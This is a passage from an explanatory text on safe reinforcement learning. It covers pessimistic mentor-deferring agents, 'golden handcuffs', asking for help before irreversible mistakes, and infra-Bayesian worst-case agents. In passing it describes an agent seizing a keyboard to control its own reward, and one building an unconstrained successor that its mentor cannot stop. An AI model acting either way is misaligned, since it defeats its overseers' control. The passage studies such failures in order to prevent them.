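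Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor, while the probability that it asks the mentor for help falls to zero. But *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (michaelcohen, 2020), a forum post about the work, acknowledges that an agent pessimistic enough to be safe might never become much better than people. The post presents moderate pessimism as more promising. Suppose an agent's reward could depend either on how satisfied its operators are or on which keys someone presses on a certain computer. An agent that believes the reward depends on the keys might seize the keyboard. A pessimistic agent that considers both explanations possible would not, because seizing the keyboard would make the operators unhappy. Rohin Shah, commenting on the post, doubted that a method with no knowledge of human values could rule out every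 catastrophe and still be useful enough to replace other techniques.

### Making ordinary expected reward do the work

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes a successor to this agent that maximises expected reward instead of following a worst-case rule. Real rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows them to fall as low as −L. After long experience of good rewards, the agent therefore believes that trying something new could gain it little and lose it a lot. This resembles the earlier argument that an ordinary planner will be careful if the possible losses are large enough.

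If the agent gives probability p to receiving −L for ever from now on, the value of its best plan is at most

1 × (1 − p) − L × p = 1 − (L + 1) × p

When the value falls to −1 or below, a mentor takes over. With L = 1,999, a probability of one in a thousand is enough to trigger this. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if L is large enough, the agent's own optimising never triggers a given simple event before a mentor has done so. Each extra bit in the shortest description of the event doubles the L the proof requires.

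They also prove how fast the agent catches up with its best mentor, which the earlier paper could not do. In the proof, mentors take over at random for stretches of time, with a frequency that shrinks slowly towards zero. If the agent discounts rewards by 1 per cent per step, mentors still control about 70 per cent of the steps around the millionth, and about a quarter around the billionth. The prior again ranges over all computable environments, so this agent can't be run either. Like a quantilizer, it gives up good actions along with bad ones, including any that would achieve superhuman results its mentors could not reach. It might also build a successor without these constraints, which a mentor might be powerless to stop.

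### Asking for help before an irreversible mistake

If an untried action could lead to lasting success or lasting ruin, an agent cannot tell which by reasoning from past rewards. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) work out when a mentor can solve this problem without a posterior. Their agent makes T decisions, each with some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and its overall chance of safety is the product of these probabilities. The agent never sees the probabilities and can only ask the mentor what to do.

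A mentor alone is provably not enough to prevent catastrophe. In the worst case, an agent that asks for help on a shrinking share of its decisions becomes almost certain to cause a catastrophe as the number of decisions grows, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many sections, so that advice about one section doesn't help in the others. An agent that seldom asks must guess in most sections, and the small risks from wrong guesses add up.

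Two assumptions make the problem solvable. One is that the agent knows a class of policies that contains the mentor's and is simple enough to learn. The other, which the paper calls local generalization, is that advice carries over between similar situations:

|safety of the right action here − safety of the action advised at s′| ≤ K × distance from here to s′

The agent learns to predict the mentor's action, and asks for help unless the mentor has already advised that action in a situation close enough to the present one. Learning limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and the distance rule limits how bad each one can be. If K is 0.01 and the agent asks whenever the closest such situation is more than 0.1 away, each mistake adds at most 0.001 to the risk, so 20 mistakes add at most 0.02.

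As T grows, the agent's extra risk compared with the mentor shrinks to zero, and so does the share of decisions on which it asks for help. The speed depends on n, the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Under the 2024 guarantee, the number of questions grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) reduces this to about T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), with the extra risk shrinking as T^(−1/(2n+2)). With two dimensions and a million decisions, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the first formula gives about 250,000 questions and the second 100,000. With ten dimensions, the second formula gives about 530,000, and it would take 10²² decisions for the share of questions to fall to a tenth.

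The 2025 paper also extends the result to agents whose actions determine which situations they face next. Such an agent's average reward per step approaches the mentor's, even though some errors are permanent and nobody resets the agent. This is stronger than showing that the agent avoids disaster, which it could often do by doing nothing.

These proofs do not use a hypothesis class of rewards, so they avoid the failure that affects a posterior over rewards. The agent relies instead on its measure of distance. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a 3 mm and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray, which normally carry similar risks. If the risk jumps at 3 mm, a sound measure has to place the two far apart. The agent needs to know only how far away the nearest relevant example is, not how the measure works. But the network that could barely tell dogs from cats had no sound measure, and without one,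 a robot that saw lava as a kind of dirt would not ask about it.

For cases where no mentor is available, Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, replaces the mentor with the option of doing nothing. The agent may experiment only where it can guarantee that an error will not be catastrophic, which in practice means in situations that are not too unfamiliar. If every situation is too unfamiliar, the agent has no safe way to begin and cannot perform well.

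### Sets of probabilities instead of one posterior

A Bayesian has to give every possibility a probability, even those they know nothing about. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) uses a bet on a ball drawn from an urn to illustrate a different rule. Suppose the bet pays 100 if the ball is red, and the bettor knows only that the probability of red is between 0.4 and 0.6. A cautious bettor judges the bet by the lowest probability and pays at most 40 for it. They would also pay at most 40 for the opposite bet, which pays 100 if the ball is not red. A Bayesian who settles on 0.5 would pay up to 50 for either bet.

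Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning in which each hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions. The agent judges a policy by its worst case within the set, while still averaging over anything that has a meaningful probability. A hypothesis can therefore describe part of the world and leave the rest open. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two slot machines. The first pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with one between 0.4 and 0.8. Something unknown, possibly an opponent, picks new probabilities within these limits each round. The agent always plays the second machine, which guarantees it an average of at least 0.4. It assumes nothing about how the probabilities are picked within the limits, so it can't be wrong about that, but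 the guarantee depends on the limits being right.

A planner that chooses the plan with the best worst case can abandon that plan after learning something new, unless it updates carefully. Suppose a coin toss sends a robot to the garage or the lawn. In the garage it earns 10 under one hypothesis and 0 under the other. On the lawn, mowing earns 0 under the first and 6 under the second, while waiting earns 4 under both. Before the toss, a plan to mow averages 5 under the first hypothesis and 3 under the second, while a plan to wait averages 7 and 2, so mowing has the better worst case. But if the robot reaches the lawn and considers only the rewards still available, it switches to waiting, because mowing could earn 0 and waiting is sure to earn 4. The infra-Bayesian update prevents this by crediting each hypothesis with the expected reward it predicted from the branch that did not happen, here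 5 and 0 points. The totals are then the same as before the toss, and the robot mows.

Aryal and colleagues built the first working agent of this kind and tested it on a pair of machines that might contain a trap. One machine pays out with probability 0.7 and the other with 0.3, and the agent has to learn which one pays out more often. In risky worlds, but not in safe ones, the better machine also has a small chance of losing the agent 1,000 points. The infra-Bayesian agent plans for whichever kind of world is worse, without assigning a probability to either. The Bayesian agents start with a probability that the world is risky, which may be badly wrong.

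| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent avoided the disaster that a bad prior caused, but a Bayesian with the right prior did just as well in risky worlds. In safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent lost almost a hundred times as much as the Bayesian, which is equivalent to choosing the worse machine on about 99 of every 100 pulls.

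The trap was also among the possibilities that every agent considered, so the experiment tests protection against wrong probabilities, not against a missing hypothesis. Only the slot-machine example illustrates the theory's larger promise, that a set can contain the truth without anyone having described it exactly. So far the agent handles only problems with a few outcomes and no lasting states, and its total loss still grows in proportion to time. Aryal and colleagues list larger hypothesis classes and neural networks as open problems.

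For unfamiliar terrain, someone still has to decide how wide the set should be. If the set allows lava to be worth anything from −100 to +10, the robot stays away. If the lowest value is −6, the robot makes the same mistake as the planners whose candidates went no lower. If the set allows every action to be equally disastrous, all the worst cases are the same and the robot has no basis for choosing.

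### What each remedy requires people to trust

| Remedy | What has to be trustworthy | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the fit | Examples in which people's aims are known | Wrong rewards that fit, and situations absent from the data |
| Tempering or a probability floor | The prior and its list of hypotheses | Anything not on the list |
| Pessimistic agent or golden handcuffs | A very wide prior, and a mentor | Harms too complex for the class, or caused by the mentor |
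| Asking in unfamiliar situations | A mentor, and a measure of distance | Dangers that look familiar |
| Sets of probabilities | The limits of the set | Anything outside the limits |

Trusting a mentor requires less of the person than the off-switch game does, where the person has to judge whether the robot's plan is harmful. Cohen and Hutter's agent needs only a mentor who is very unlikely to carry out a dangerous sequence of actions. They point out that this may be true even of a mentor who would fail to recognise such a sequence, because dangerous sequences are complicated. Engineers can also examine a mentor's record before deployment, but they have no record from which to check whether a prior includes a danger that nobody has met.

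The robot is still limited by what its mentor knows. A person can tell a robot to go round lava, but may have no better idea than the robot whether a new chemical is safe to heat. Asking then gets the robot only a guess, and under the guarantees from Plaut and colleagues it will do almost as well as the person guessing, but not necessarily better. An outside measurement, such as a small laboratory test of the chemical, could do better if someone thinks to make it before the robot acts.
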